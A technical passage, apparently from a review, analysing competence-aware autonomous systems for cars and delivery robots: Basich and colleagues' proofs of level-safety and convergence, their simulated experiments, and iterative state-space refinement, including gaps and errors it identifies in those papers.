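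#### The proof of level-safety

A system is *level-safe* if its profile contains only levels that the human authority would allow. If $\kappa^{H}(s,a)$ is the set of levels that the person would allow for action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

$$\kappa(s,a) \subseteq \kappa^{H}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Basich and colleagues prove that a system that starts level-safe stays level-safe under gated exploration. The profile changes only when the person agrees to a new level, and $\kappa^{H}$ by definition contains every level the person would agree to. Each added level therefore comes from $\kappa^{H}$, so the larger profile is still level-safe.

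The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definition. $\kappa^{H}$ contains every level that the person would allow with nonzero probability, so one absent-minded yes is enough for a level to count as allowed. The rule also sets no limit on how often the robot can ask. If a person agrees by mistake to 2 per cent of such requests, the chance of at least one mistaken yes passes 50 per cent after 35 requests. Level-safety protects the person's control over permissions, but it prevents accidents only to the extent that the person grants permissions well.

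Gated exploration also has no step that removes a level. This is mainly a problem for unsupervised autonomy, where a mistaken permission can stay in use indefinitely because there are no overrides to raise its expected cost. Under supervised autonomy, repeated overrides raise that cost until the planner stops using the level.

### Which action an override refers to

The loop attaches each signal to the action the robot is carrying out when the signal arrives, so the robot labels the wrong action if a person responds too late or too early. A driver who dislikes the way the car edged out may brake only after the car has moved on to its next action. Another may brake during Edge because a van is approaching and Go seems likely to come next.

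Such errors can change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the car edges out ten times under supervision, and four times the driver brakes only to prevent the Go that seems to be coming. The counting rule then estimates a 7/12 chance that Edge will go uninterrupted. With the example's costs, supervised edging has an expected cost of 14.5, compared with 11 for human control, so the car hands over the wheel. The driver had no objection to edging, and the car has learned nothing about Go.

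Basich and colleagues recognised this in 2022 and listed delayed and anticipatory feedback as problems for future work. They also left the transfer of control, which may take an indefinite amount of time, out of their model. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, takes up anticipatory feedback. The original model assumes *reactive* feedback, which concerns the robot's current state and action. The dissertation proposes a model that also learns from *proactive* feedback, which a person gives based on what they infer the robot will soon do. Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein (2023) pursued the same subject later that year in *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback*.

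One way to build such a model is to describe how a worried supervisor decides to step in. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) do this in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, where the chance of a "stop" signal depends on how much danger lies ahead. One parameter sets how far ahead the supervisor looks, and another sets how worried the supervisor is. The learner then infers from the stops which behaviour is dangerous. In their experiments, people's stop signals matched the model reasonably well. For the overtaking car, this approach would let an override during Edge count partly against Go.

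However, the robot would also have to estimate what the person expects it to do. A driver who misjudges the car's next move may brake to prevent something the car was never going to do.

The timing of an intervention may carry information too, and a CAS discards it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied people who physically correct a robot's motion when they think it is failing or about to fail. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in from seven features of the motion, including the distance to the goal and how clearly the path showed where the robot was heading. The model takes in the whole sequence of movements because the researchers think the decision to intervene depends on what came before, whereas a CAS records only the current state and the last level. When they added the timing of a correction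 to its location and initial direction, the robot could infer the person's goal more accurately from the start of the correction. Timing helped little with learning precise task constraints.

Wang and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent. If drivers do the same, a car that improves could receive more overrides and learn to act alone less often.

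### The Amherst navigation experiment

Basich and colleagues tested the learning loop on their car in a simulated Amherst. At each junction, the car can tell whether pedestrians are present, whether something blocks its view and how many other vehicles are there, up to four. Turning or going straight has a cost of 10 and always succeeds, while waiting has a cost of 1. On a road, the car can continue or overtake an obstruction, and each attempt has a cost of 1. Overtaking succeeds 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the number of lanes.

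Under their rules, the simulated supervisors objected to overtaking on a single-lane road. They objected to a right turn only if the view was blocked and both a pedestrian and another vehicle were at the junction. They were stricter about other manoeuvres at junctions, and could object even with a clear view if a pedestrian and more than two vehicles were there. In all other cases they let the car proceed.

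The supervisors differed only in their *consistency*, the nominal probability of giving the correct signal. Three had a fixed consistency of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. The fourth started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after each trip, to represent a person getting to know the car. When a supervisor was not following the rules, the program picked a signal at random, which was sometimes correct. Under supervision there are only two signals, so the supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 was correct 90 per cent of the time.

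Human involvement cost the same as in the single-action example, except that an override cost 10 instead of 30. These costs encourage the car to gather evidence from the start. If the estimated chance of an override is 1/2, supervision adds an expected 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 to the cost of the manoeuvre, compared with 10 for human control.

The program, rather than a simulated person, answered the car's requests for permission. When the car drew unsupervised autonomy, the program added it if the predicted chance of an override was below 0.15. The experiment tested how well the car predicted its supervisor, but not how people decide whether to grant a new level. By the simple counting rule, five supervised actions without an override would be enough to meet this limit. In the separate overtaking simulation, the limit was 0.05, which would require 19 such actions. Learning was slower there, taking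 slightly more than 100 signals, and Basich and colleagues attribute this to the stricter limit.

#### Results

On one fixed route with the 0.9 supervisor, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to lower both its predicted cost and its average cost over 100 simulated trips. Basich and colleagues then gave the car 100 trips between random places. With each of the four supervisors, it became level-optimal in every state it could reach, meaning it acted at its competence there. The 0.8 supervisor had to give about twice as many signals as the more consistent ones.

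The settings suggest two reasons for the difference. In situations where the 0.8 supervisor should object, it overrides 90 per cent of the time. Excluding the cost of the manoeuvre itself, supervision costs 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as human control, so the car has little basis for choosing between them. With a perfectly consistent supervisor, supervision costs 11 and human control costs 10. In situations where the 0.8 supervisor should be content, it overrides 10 per cent of the time, which is close to the 0.15 limit for unsupervised driving. By the counting rule, one override in ten actions gives an estimate of 0.167, which is above the limit, so the car has to keep collecting signals.

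The car needed about as many signals from the supervisor whose consistency rose from 0.6 as from those whose consistency stayed at 0.9 or 1.0. Basich and colleagues take this as evidence that a CAS can cope with a person who understands it poorly at first. The test was mild, however, because this supervisor was perfectly consistent from the fifth trip on. A person who took months to understand the car could be a much harder case.

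For comparison, Basich and colleagues simulated a car that planned without any model of its own competence and always drove under supervision. Its supervisor gave signals at a steady rate throughout the 100 trips, whereas the CAS needed fewer and fewer. The CAS also had a much lower average cost on the fixed route. But the comparison car could neither drive unsupervised nor hand over control in advance, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from learning and how much from having more levels. A car with all four levels and a sensible fixed rule, such as handing over at crowded junctions with a blocked view, would have been a stronger baseline.

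Part of the fall in signals also follows from the set-up, since the simulated supervisors never overrode unsupervised driving. Because every manoeuvre at a junction succeeded, the supervisors' objections there did not prevent any accidents. The experiment measures how quickly a car can learn a supervisor's rules and plan around them, assuming the rules are worth following.

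## When the learning converges, and what the proof needs

In the Amherst simulation, the car became level-optimal with all four of its supervisors. Basich and colleagues had argued in 2020 that this should happen under certain conditions, with a competence-aware system (CAS) ending up acting at its competence everywhere, whatever it first guessed about its human. They restated the argument in 2022 with some changes. Both versions describe what happens as the number of signals grows without limit, so neither establishes how many are enough. Both printed proofs also have gaps. One gap is easy to repair, but closing the other requires changing how the robot explores.

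### The two results

Let $\lambda_t$ be the robot's estimate of the feedback profile after $t$ signals, and $\lambda^{H}$ the human's true profile. The first result is that the estimate approaches the truth,

$$\lambda_t \to \lambda^{H} \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and that the system becomes *λ-stationary*, meaning that new signals no longer change which level is best. Basich and colleagues measure this with the *expected value of sample information*, which is how much better the robot could expect to do if it saw one more signal before choosing a level. In a λ-stationary system, this value is zero for every state and action.

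The second result is that the system then becomes level-optimal:

$$\pi^*(\bar s) = \big(a,\, \chi(\bar s, a)\big) \quad \text{for every } \bar s$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy the planner returns, and $\chi$ is the competence, which is the least-cost level under $\lambda^{H}$. The equation covers only the action the policy takes in each state. A car that always edges out from behind the truck can therefore be level-optimal there without having learned how much help it would need for Go.

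### The conditions

Taken together, the two versions require the following:

1. There is one human authority, whose feedback is *stationary*. For a given state, last level, action and new level, the chance of each signal never changes, and earlier events have no effect on it.
2. No pair of state and action is *starved*, which means that the robot keeps collecting signals for every pair without end.
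3. The robot starts with a profile that contains only levels the person would allow.
4. The person would allow the best level. A path of adjacent levels also leads to it from the starting profile, and the person would allow every level on the path.
5. The robot follows gated exploration, in which it asks the person before trying a new level. In the 2022 version, it stops exploring once the value of one more signal is below a small threshold for every pair, and from then on uses the cheapest level it is permitted.

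Basich and colleagues also assume that the person is consistent, apart from some noise, but neither proof uses this assumption. A person who answered every request by tossing a coin would meet the proofs' conditions. The robot would learn that the chance of approval is 1/2 and, with the costs in the single-action example, would correctly keep asking.

The fourth condition can fail in ordinary situations. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might be willing to let it cross a courtyard alone but not to stand and watch it. If the robot starts with human control and verified autonomy, it cannot propose an unsupervised crossing without first moving through supervised autonomy, which the owner always refuses. The robot will ask before every crossing, although both would be better off if it went alone.

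Stationarity is harder to defend. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that it implies that the person knows the robot well from the first day. They reply that people's reactions will settle as they watch the robot work, as long as its abilities stay the same, and that early mistakes then make no difference in the limit. This is correct, but convergence can be slow. Suppose that a new driver rejects 25 of the first 50 requests and approves everything after that. Under the counting rule from the previous section, the robot needs another 391 approvals before its estimate passes 16/17, the point at which supervision becomes a better choice than asking. An update that changes the robot's abilities may also change how the driver reacts, and those reactions then have to settle again.

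Mahmud and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the original model, later wrote that it treats the human as a "stationary black box oracle". They say it assumes perfect consistency, which is stricter than the proofs require, but they are right to object to its assumption of a single unchanging operator. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each manoeuvre, whether the car has the relaxed supervisor, who overrides 5 per cent of the time, or the nervous one, who overrides 95 per cent of the time. The overall chance of an override is a steady 50 per cent, so the robot receives stationary feedback. With the cost values used earlier, supervision costs 6 and human control costs 10. The car therefore settles on supervision with both people, although human control would cost slightly less with the nervous one.

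Mahmud and colleagues respond by adding the operator's identity and condition to the state, so the probabilities need to stay fixed only for a given operator in a given condition. They report the same convergence guarantees for this model, as does *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*. Shekhar and colleagues move further from the assumption of a stationary human, since their planner accounts for how the robot's present choices will affect the person's later engagement.

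### The first proof and its repair

The first step is to show that the estimate converges. Basich and colleagues assumed this in 2020, then in 2022 derived it from the *law of large numbers*, by which the observed frequency of an event approaches its true probability as independent trials accumulate. If a driver has a 90 per cent chance of approving a request to edge out in a certain situation, the share of approvals in the robot's records for that situation will approach 90 per cent.

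The law applies to an estimate that counts signals separately for each situation, but not automatically to the random forests in the 2022 experiments, which pool labels from similar situations. If a forest keeps grouping together two junctions where the driver reacts differently, its prediction can settle on a blend of the two reactions.

Convergence can also be slow. If the true chance of approval in the single-action example is 0.95, just above the threshold of 16/17 (about 0.941), the robot needs about 2,400 signals for that one situation before the gap between the two equals two standard errors of the estimate. The wrong choice then adds only 0.15 to the cost of each action, because supervision costs 3.5 and asking costs 3.65. If the two costs were equal, the robot could switch between the levels forever at no loss. The theorem therefore also needs either a single best level or a definition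 of level-optimality that allows ties.

The second step is to show that the value of another signal falls to zero. Basich and colleagues define that value as

$$\sum_{\sigma} \max_{l} \int U(\lambda,l)\,\lambda(\sigma\mid l)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda \;-\; \max_{l} \int U(\lambda,l)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the possible signals, $U(\lambda,l)$ is the value of acting at level $l$ if $\lambda$ is the true profile, and $p(\lambda)$ is the robot's current belief about the profile. The second term is the best the robot can expect without another signal, and the first is meant to be the best it can expect with one.

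As the estimate converges, the belief narrows to a *point mass*, which puts all the probability on $\lambda^{H}$. The integrals then disappear and leave

$$\sum_{\sigma} \max_{l} U(\lambda^{H},l)\,\lambda^{H}(\sigma\mid l) \;-\; \max_{l} U(\lambda^{H},l)$$

The printed proof moves the sum over signals inside the maximum, where the probabilities add up to 1, and concludes that the difference is zero. This step is valid if the same level gives the maximum for every signal. It generally fails in a CAS because approvals arrive only at one level and overrides at another.

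Two levels are enough for a counterexample. If the driver approves every request and never overrides, asking has a cost of 3 and supervision has a cost of 2 in the single-action example. The formula takes the maximum, so these costs enter as −3 and −2.

| Signal | Asking | Supervision | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | −3 × 1 = −3 | −2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| No feedback | −3 × 0 = 0 | −2 × 1 = −2 | 0 |

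Disapprovals and overrides have zero probability, so the first term is 0. The second term is the larger of −3 and −2, which is −2. The formula therefore gives the next signal a value of 0 − (−2) = 2, although the robot can already predict that signal with certainty.

The mistake is that one symbol, $l$, stands for two different levels: the one at which the robot receives the signal and the one it chooses afterwards. Let $m$ be the level that produces the signal and keep it fixed. The value of another signal is then

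$$\sum_{\sigma} \max_{l} \int U(\lambda,l)\,\lambda(\sigma\mid m)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda \;-\; \max_{l} \int U(\lambda,l)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

With a point mass at $\lambda^{H}$, this becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{\sigma} \lambda^{H}(\sigma\mid m)\Big)\max_{l} U(\lambda^{H},l) \;-\; \max_{l} U(\lambda^{H},l) = 0$$

because the probabilities of the signals at level $m$ add up to 1. In words, a robot that is already certain of the profile will believe the same thing after any signal, so it will choose the same level. The first result therefore survives, provided that small changes in the estimate cause only small changes in the expected costs.

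### Why the second proof fails

The second proof starts with a robot that has learned the human's true profile and can therefore work out the best level for every action, but still needs permission to use that level. Basich and colleagues point out that gated exploration always has a nonzero chance of reaching that level, and conclude that the system becomes level-optimal.

That would follow if the robot explored forever. But under the 2022 rule, exploration stops after a finite time, so the robot may stop before it succeeds. Suppose that in each round the robot has a one in ten chance of proposing the missing level and getting a yes. If exploration stops after 20 rounds, the chance that it never gets permission is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. If the best level is two steps away, the robot needs two permissions in turn, and the chance of failure is about 39 per cent. The overtaking task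 has 150 pairs of state and action. If each pair needed one new permission, the robot would on average fail to get it for about 18 of them.

The stopping rule can also end exploration much too early, because it accounts for the value of only one more signal. In the single-action example, one approval raises the robot's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. Another approval would raise it to 3/4, and a disapproval would lower it to 1/2. Asking is the best choice at all three values, so the next signal cannot change the decision and has an expected value of zero. A robot facing only this decision would therefore stop exploring after a single approval.

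If the human would approve 99 per cent of the time, supervision is the best level. But if the robot doesn't yet have permission to use supervision, it will never ask for it. It can collect approvals until its estimate of that rate is nearly perfect and still lack permission. A single signal may have no value because it wouldn't change the robot's choice, even when sixteen in a row would.

The natural fix is to let the robot keep proposing levels forever, but less and less often. The proposals must not become rare too quickly. Suppose the chance of drawing the missing level at the $k$th independent opportunity is proportional to $1/k$. These chances sum to infinity, so the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard theorem of probability, guarantees that the robot will draw the level infinitely often. A person with some fixed chance of saying yes will then eventually do so. If the chance of a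 draw is instead proportional to $1/k^2$, the sum is finite and the guarantee no longer holds.

Permission alone doesn't produce labels, so the robot must also use each permitted level from time to time, even one that doesn't seem worthwhile at first, like supervision in the single-action example.

A robot that never stops proposing levels will eventually obtain the permission it needs. The drawback of this repair is that the robot will also eventually obtain every other permission within reach that the person has a fixed chance of granting by mistake. Level-safety does not rule out these permissions.

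### Starved states

The theorem's requirement of endless signals conflicts with the robot's goal. A good planner finds a good route and keeps to it, so the robot stops visiting most other states. The planner also avoids actions it expects to be worse. Gated exploration does not prevent this, because it varies the level of autonomy without sending the robot to new places or making it try a different action. The designers must therefore prevent starvation themselves or hope it does not occur.

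Unsupervised driving makes the problem worse because it removes the person who would send the signals. In their 2020 overtaking simulation, Basich and colleagues found that the car was level-optimal in nearly 90 per cent of states after fewer than 60 signals, most of them from the first 20 episodes. It then stopped improving because it had found a way past the obstacle that used only unsupervised actions, so it received no more feedback. It had visited the remaining states too rarely or not at all. In the 2022 version, the car became level-optimal in all the states it could reach, but not in the whole state space, because it could never enter part of it. Gaps in states the car can never enter are harmless, but gaps in states it merely avoids may matter as soon as its task changes.

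### The campus delivery robot

In 2020, Basich and colleagues tested the effect of starvation with a simulated robot that carried packages around a campus. Crosswalks had no, light or heavy traffic. Some also had a poorer view of the road, but the robot's model didn't include visibility. Doors were blue, green or red. The robot could see the colours, but their meaning changed from building to building, so it had to learn from human feedback which doors it could open by itself.

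In the first experiment, the robot made the same delivery in every episode. In the second, the program picked a new starting room and destination each time, so that the robot would eventually cover the whole campus. Basich and colleagues averaged the results over ten trials.

| | Same delivery | Random deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Level-optimal by episode 150 | Almost 100% of reachable states; about 90% of all states | About 95% of all states |
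| Level-optimal by episode 450 | Not reported | Close to 100% of all states |
| Signals needed to approach 100% | About 275, for reachable states | About 375, for all states |

With a fixed delivery, the expected cost of the trip rose at first and then fell steadily. The robot learned its own route almost perfectly, but its score for the whole campus stayed near 90 per cent because it had no reason to revisit the other states. Even among the states it had visited, the score was only about 90 per cent, because the robot stopped visiting some of them before it had learned how to act there.

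The high score for reachable states depends partly on where the robot's policy can take it. Basich and colleagues count a state as reachable if the policy could lead to it in that episode, so a robot can raise the score either by learning the right level at a difficult crosswalk or by going around the crosswalk. Both may be sensible ways to deliver a package, but only the first prepares the robot for a delivery that requires crossing there.

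Random deliveries gave better coverage for a similar amount of human effort. By episode 150, the robot had received about as many signals as in the fixed task and was level-optimal in about 5 percentage points more of the state space. Learning the last few per cent took another 300 episodes because the robot visited some places very rarely. Basich and colleagues conclude that a robot trained this way could handle an unfamiliar delivery almost optimally from the start. That is plausible for deliveries between rooms on the same campus, the only kind they tested.

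A fixed task can also limit what a robot learns about the places it does visit. In a second campus simulation later in 2020, Basich and colleagues gave the robot a way to add missing features to its description of the world. On a fixed route it used only one crosswalk, and the feedback there varied too little for the robot to discover which features mattered at crosswalks in general.

For the first campus study, Basich and colleagues also recorded how the robot divided its actions among the four levels during the fixed delivery:

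| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

At first the robot asked for approval before nearly half of its actions. By episode 25 it relied mainly on supervision, and by episode 100 it no longer used either intermediate level, acting alone wherever it expected no objection and handing over the rest. Basich and colleagues attribute this pattern to the costs of asking and supervision in this simulation and do not expect it everywhere. The percentages could come from as few as 24 actions in the first episode and 8 in the last, so the small changes between episodes 100 and 150 may mean little.

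Dropping the middle levels is efficient if the human's reactions are fixed. If they later change, the robot has few ways to find out, because it no longer asks about its actions and nobody supervises them.

### What the robot converges to

Basich and colleagues noted in the follow-up that the convergence result "says nothing about the quality" of the competence the robot reaches. They were concerned that a robot could settle on too much human help because it cannot distinguish situations that its human treats differently. The result also does not rule out a robot settling on too little help.

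In the icy manoeuvre from the earlier section on planning, the car cannot detect the ice, and its designers left the danger out of the transition probabilities. If the driver doesn't know about the ice either and permits unsupervised driving there, every condition of the theorem can still hold. The car will then settle on driving alone, which it calculates to cost 1, although the true expected cost is 26 and human control would cost 11.

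Collisions would not correct the error, because the learning loop never changes the transition probabilities. A collision is not one of the four signals, and in the 2020 model the robot receives no signals during unsupervised driving. The driver might become stricter after the first accident, but the stationarity assumption rules out such a change in feedback. The permission already given would also stay in the profile.

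The theorem guarantees that the robot's behaviour will eventually fit what the human permits, whatever costs and transition probabilities the designers have entered.

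## Telling apart situations that look the same to the robot

Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them open. Its planner records only whether a door is open or closed. Its human approves every request to open a push door and refuses every request to open a pull one. These answers are correct and consistent, but they look random to the robot because it records both kinds of door simply as closed.

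Suppose the costs are those from the single-action example and two doors in three are pull doors, so the human approves one request in three. Asking is worthwhile only when the chance of approval is above 5/13, so the robot hands over at every closed door, at a cost of 11. A robot that could distinguish the doors would open push doors under supervision at a cost of 2 and hand over only at pull doors, for an average cost of 8. Yet the first robot is already level-optimal, because human control is the lowest-cost level for "closed door".

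In 2020, Basich and colleagues proposed a remedy called *iterative state space refinement*, in which the robot looks for feedback that seems random and adds a feature that explains it. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues revised the method and tried it on a physical robot. The 2022 article tested it on the two simulated driving tasks.

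### Indiscriminate states and discriminators

A *feature* is one item in the description of a state, such as the traffic at a crosswalk. The planner uses only a small *active* set of the features that the robot's sensors supply. The robot stores the rest, the *inactive* features, with each label in case they turn out to matter.

A state is *indiscriminate* if there is at least one action for which the robot cannot predict any signal with enough confidence:

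$$\lambda(\sigma \mid s,a) \le 1-\delta \quad \text{for every signal } \sigma$$

The designers choose $\delta$, the *discrimination slack*. With $\delta = 0.2$, the robot flags a state unless it gives some signal a probability above 0.8. The slack has to be larger than the human's error rate, or ordinary mistakes would make well-described states look indiscriminate. It also has to be smaller than $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of signals, because the most likely signal always has a probability of at least $1/n$. With a larger slack, the robot would never flag anything.

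The published settings break the second rule. The 2020 and 2021 papers both give $\delta = 0.95$ with four signals, so the robot would flag a state only if every signal had a probability of 0.05 or less. This can never happen, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. Basich and colleagues presumably meant that the robot needed 95 per cent confidence.

A *discriminator* is an inactive feature, or group of inactive features, that improves the robot's predictions by at least a chosen amount. Groups matter because some features are informative only together. If a driver objects only when it rains at night, rain and darkness each predict the objections weakly, but the combination predicts them well.

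### The refinement algorithm

One run of the algorithm adds at most one discriminator, and the robot repeats it as labels accumulate:

1. The robot lists its indiscriminate states.
2. It drops those that could look indiscriminate by chance. In 2020 it required at least 30 visits. Later versions calculate how likely the labels would be if the human had one correct answer and usually gave it.
3. It picks one of the remaining states at random. It then sets aside part of its labels (a quarter in the campus experiments) for testing and trains on the rest.
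4. It searches for inactive features that are linked to the signals in that state. The 2020 version ranks them by correlation. Later versions use a standard technique that favours features which predict the signals without duplicating one another.
5. For each candidate, it trains a new feedback profile that includes the candidate.
6. It tests these profiles on the labels it set aside and keeps the best one. The score is the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.
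7. It adds the winning candidate only if the improvement is large enough. In 2021 the new score had to be above 0.5 and beat the old one by at least 0.05. In 2022 it had to be above 0 and beat the old one by at least 0.2.
8. It recalculates $\lambda$ and $\tau$ from the labels it already has, and the planner solves the larger problem.

The human does no extra work, because the robot reinterprets old feedback instead of asking for more.

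Both later papers give two incompatible versions of the chance test in step 2. In the pseudocode, the robot keeps a state if a consistent human would have been unlikely to produce its labels, but in the text, it keeps a state if a consistent human would have been likely to produce them. Only the pseudocode version serves the test's purpose, because labels that a consistent human would often produce need no further explanation.

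### A worked example

Suppose a car has overtaken parked trucks 20 times under supervision. The driver let it finish 12 times and overrode it 8 times. Another car was waiting behind every time the driver overrode it, and none was waiting the other 12 times.

| State description | Overtakes | Overrides | Estimated chance of no override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck ahead | 20 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Truck ahead, nobody behind | 12 | 0 | 1 |
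| Truck ahead, car waiting behind | 8 | 8 | 0 |

At 0.6 the state is indiscriminate for any reasonable slack. If the driver gives the correct signal at least 90 per cent of the time and letting the car finish is always correct, the probability of eight or more mistaken overrides in 20 overtakes is at most about 1 in 2,400, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One override in three overtakes would give a similar estimate, 0.67, but would be much weaker evidence, because a driver who is wrong 10 per cent of the time would make at least one mistake in three overtakes about 27 per cent of the time.

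The robot then trains on 15 of the overtakes and tests on the other five, which might include two overrides. The old profile always predicts "no override" and scores 0, because a constant prediction carries no information. The profile with the new feature gets all five right and scores 1, so the feature passes validation.

Before the change, supervision costs 32 − 30 × 0.6 = 14 in the single-action example and human control costs 11, so a car choosing between them hands over control at every truck. After the change, it overtakes under supervision at a cost of 2 when nobody is behind and hands over control at a cost of 11 when somebody is. The average cost falls from 11 to 5.6.

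But the car must first collect the 20 labels, and with these costs supervision looks worse than human control whenever the estimate is below 0.7. A car that gave up supervision after 20 visits would never examine the state under the 2020 rule, which requires 30.

### Overrides by two safety drivers

Basich and colleagues had evidence from a real car that drivers react to things a planner leaves out. They analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype that could either drive under supervision or hand over full control. For each driver, they correlated three override signals with the 11 features in the car's model.

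The two drivers reacted differently. One feature's correlation with a signal was −0.06 for the first driver and −0.41 for the second. Another feature had correlations of −0.06 and 0.30. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model will suit everyone, a fair conclusion even from only two drivers.

They also state that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in size, and take this as a sign that even experts struggle to choose the features that matter to drivers. But their table lists −0.549 and −0.410 for the second driver, while the largest for the first driver is −0.399. The point still holds in a weaker form, since a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in a signal. However, low correlations do not prove that a feature is missing. The calculation takes one feature at a time, so it could miss a driver's reaction to a combination of features already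 in the model. It also cannot distinguish a driver with unknown reasons from an erratic one.

### Tests with simulated people

For the 2022 overtaking task, Basich and colleagues created three simulated people. All three objected to obvious mistakes, such as choosing Go when the view was blocked, but each also had a habit that the car's planner could not represent at first.

| Person | Also takes over when | Features the planner lacks |
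|---|---|---|
| Cautious | It is snowing, or raining at night | Weather, time of day |
| Conscientious | Another vehicle is behind and the car stops, or keeps edging after a wait | Vehicle behind, long wait |
| Rushed | The car stops, has been stuck waiting, or has priority and does not go | Long wait |

With refinement, the car needed fewer than 50 signals to reach or come close to 100 per cent level-optimality in the states it visited, for all three people. Without refinement, it settled on human control in a large part of the state space. With the cautious person, for example, human control would be right in snow and wrong in sunshine, but the car represented both the same way.

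The results in the Amherst navigation task were similar for a cautious and a conscientious person. The car added only features that these people used and left out others on its list, such as whether a vehicle was alongside.

The 2021 campus simulation was a harder test of this selectivity. The delivery robot initially considered only crosswalk traffic and whether doors were open or closed, while its human also considered visibility, pedestrian traffic, and the size of a door and how it opened. Basich and colleagues included irrelevant features that correlated with relevant ones. Door colour always matched door size in one building, and street type matched visibility with one exception. Over 200 random deliveries, the robot added four features, all relevant, and became level-optimal in roughly 100 per cent of all states and over 90 per cent of those it had visited.

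The starting figure for all states was about 93 per cent, because most places on the campus have no obstacle and the robot could act alone there from the start. The improvement of about 7 points corresponds almost exactly to the states where the robot had something to learn. An earlier run on a fixed route better shows how much refinement helps in the states where it matters. On that route, the robot without refinement stayed below 40 per cent in the states it visited, more than 40 points below the robot with refinement, and it needed over 100 more signals.

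In all these tests, the designers supplied a short list of ready-made features that included the right ones. A real robot must first extract features such as "pull door" from its sensors' images and distance readings. Basich and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a neural network might find discriminators directly in such data.

### The physical robot

The 2021 paper also reports a trial with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a set of rooms with push and pull doors. The robot's route changed twice as it learned:

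- On the first route it took the shortest way to its goal and had to ask a person to open a pull door.
- It then added door type to its description and went through a push door, but tried to use a different pull door farther on. It did not yet have enough evidence to tell whether the human objected to pull doors in general or only to the first one. After a disapproval, it asked for help.
- On the third route it used only push doors, although this was the longest way round.

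This was a demonstration, with no repeated runs or success rates. It does show that the robot needed both the right feature and labels from more than one pull door before it could generalise.

### When refinement ends

Basich and colleagues prove that refinement eventually reaches a point after which no state is indiscriminate. The main condition is that the robot can sense every feature the human uses. The human must also be consistent apart from some noise, the robot must keep collecting signals for every state-action pair, and its estimates must converge. The robot cannot keep adding features forever because the list of features is finite.

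The sensing condition often fails. If a driver overrides because of black ice that the car cannot detect, no feature on the car's list will fully explain the overrides. The car may still find a *proxy*, a feature that correlates with the real one. The campus robot could not measure pedestrian traffic, so it used the time of day. That proxy would mislead it on a holiday, when the campus is empty at noon. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can cause errors wherever the correlation does not hold.

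The proof also assumes that a useful feature will pass validation. The algorithm scores candidates by their effect on the whole feedback profile, so a feature that matters at only one door may raise the score by less than 0.05. The robot would then reject it every time, and the door would stay indiscriminate. Basich and colleagues warn that strict thresholds can miss such features, but they do not reconcile this warning with the theorem.

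Even a state that passes the test can combine situations the robot should tell apart. With a slack of 0.2, the robot never examines a state in which the driver overrides one time in ten, even if every override happens in fog. Splitting such a state on another feature can reveal the problem. Suppose the driver overrides 10 of 100 overtakes, and all 10 are among the 20 made at night. The signal in the original state is predictable, with no override 90 per cent of the time, but in the new night-time state the driver overrides half the time. Basich and colleagues remark that adding a discriminator never turns a discriminate state into an indiscriminate one, but this is true only because they treat the original state as no longer existing once the robot has split it.

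### The cost of a finer description

Each new feature multiplies the number of states. The overtaking car with three levels had 1,350 pairs of state and action. Its four inactive features are the vehicle behind, the long wait, day or night, and three kinds of weather. Adding all four would multiply the pairs by 24, to 32,400. Refinement limits this growth by adding only the features that a particular person's feedback requires. The rushed person's feedback adds one feature, for 2,700 pairs, and the cautious person's adds two, for 8,100. But the algorithm cannot remove features, so a car that has several drivers in turn could end up with most of them. Each split also leaves fewer labels per state, as when the 20 overtakes were divided into 12 and 8.

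The same growth can occur when robots learn people's preferences. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a robot may already have the feature it needs but have learned it badly. If the robot adds a new feature whenever something goes wrong, its set of features keeps growing and it becomes more likely to pick up accidental correlations. The paper's method therefore first determines whether a feature is missing or badly learned.

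*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further and uses a language model to edit the list of features in response to spoken or written corrections. If a person says not to spill coffee on a laptop, the program can add the laptop as something to avoid, broaden it to all electronics, and drop a feature that no longer matters. In simulated navigation, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the task only required adding one, but 0.59 when the robot had to broaden an existing feature. These robots learn what a person wants, whereas a competence-aware system predicts when a person will object, but the reasons for letting a robot merge and delete features apply to both.

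### Features that do not track risk

Validation favors features that help predict what the human will do, whatever the human's reason. The cautious person takes over in snow, but snow doesn't affect the car in the simulation, so the extra human driving prevents no accidents. Basich and colleagues describe a more worrying case, the conscientious person, who overrides a car that is safely waiting for oncoming traffic because of social pressure from a vehicle behind. A car that learns to expect this override will hand over control when its driver is most tempted to take a risk.

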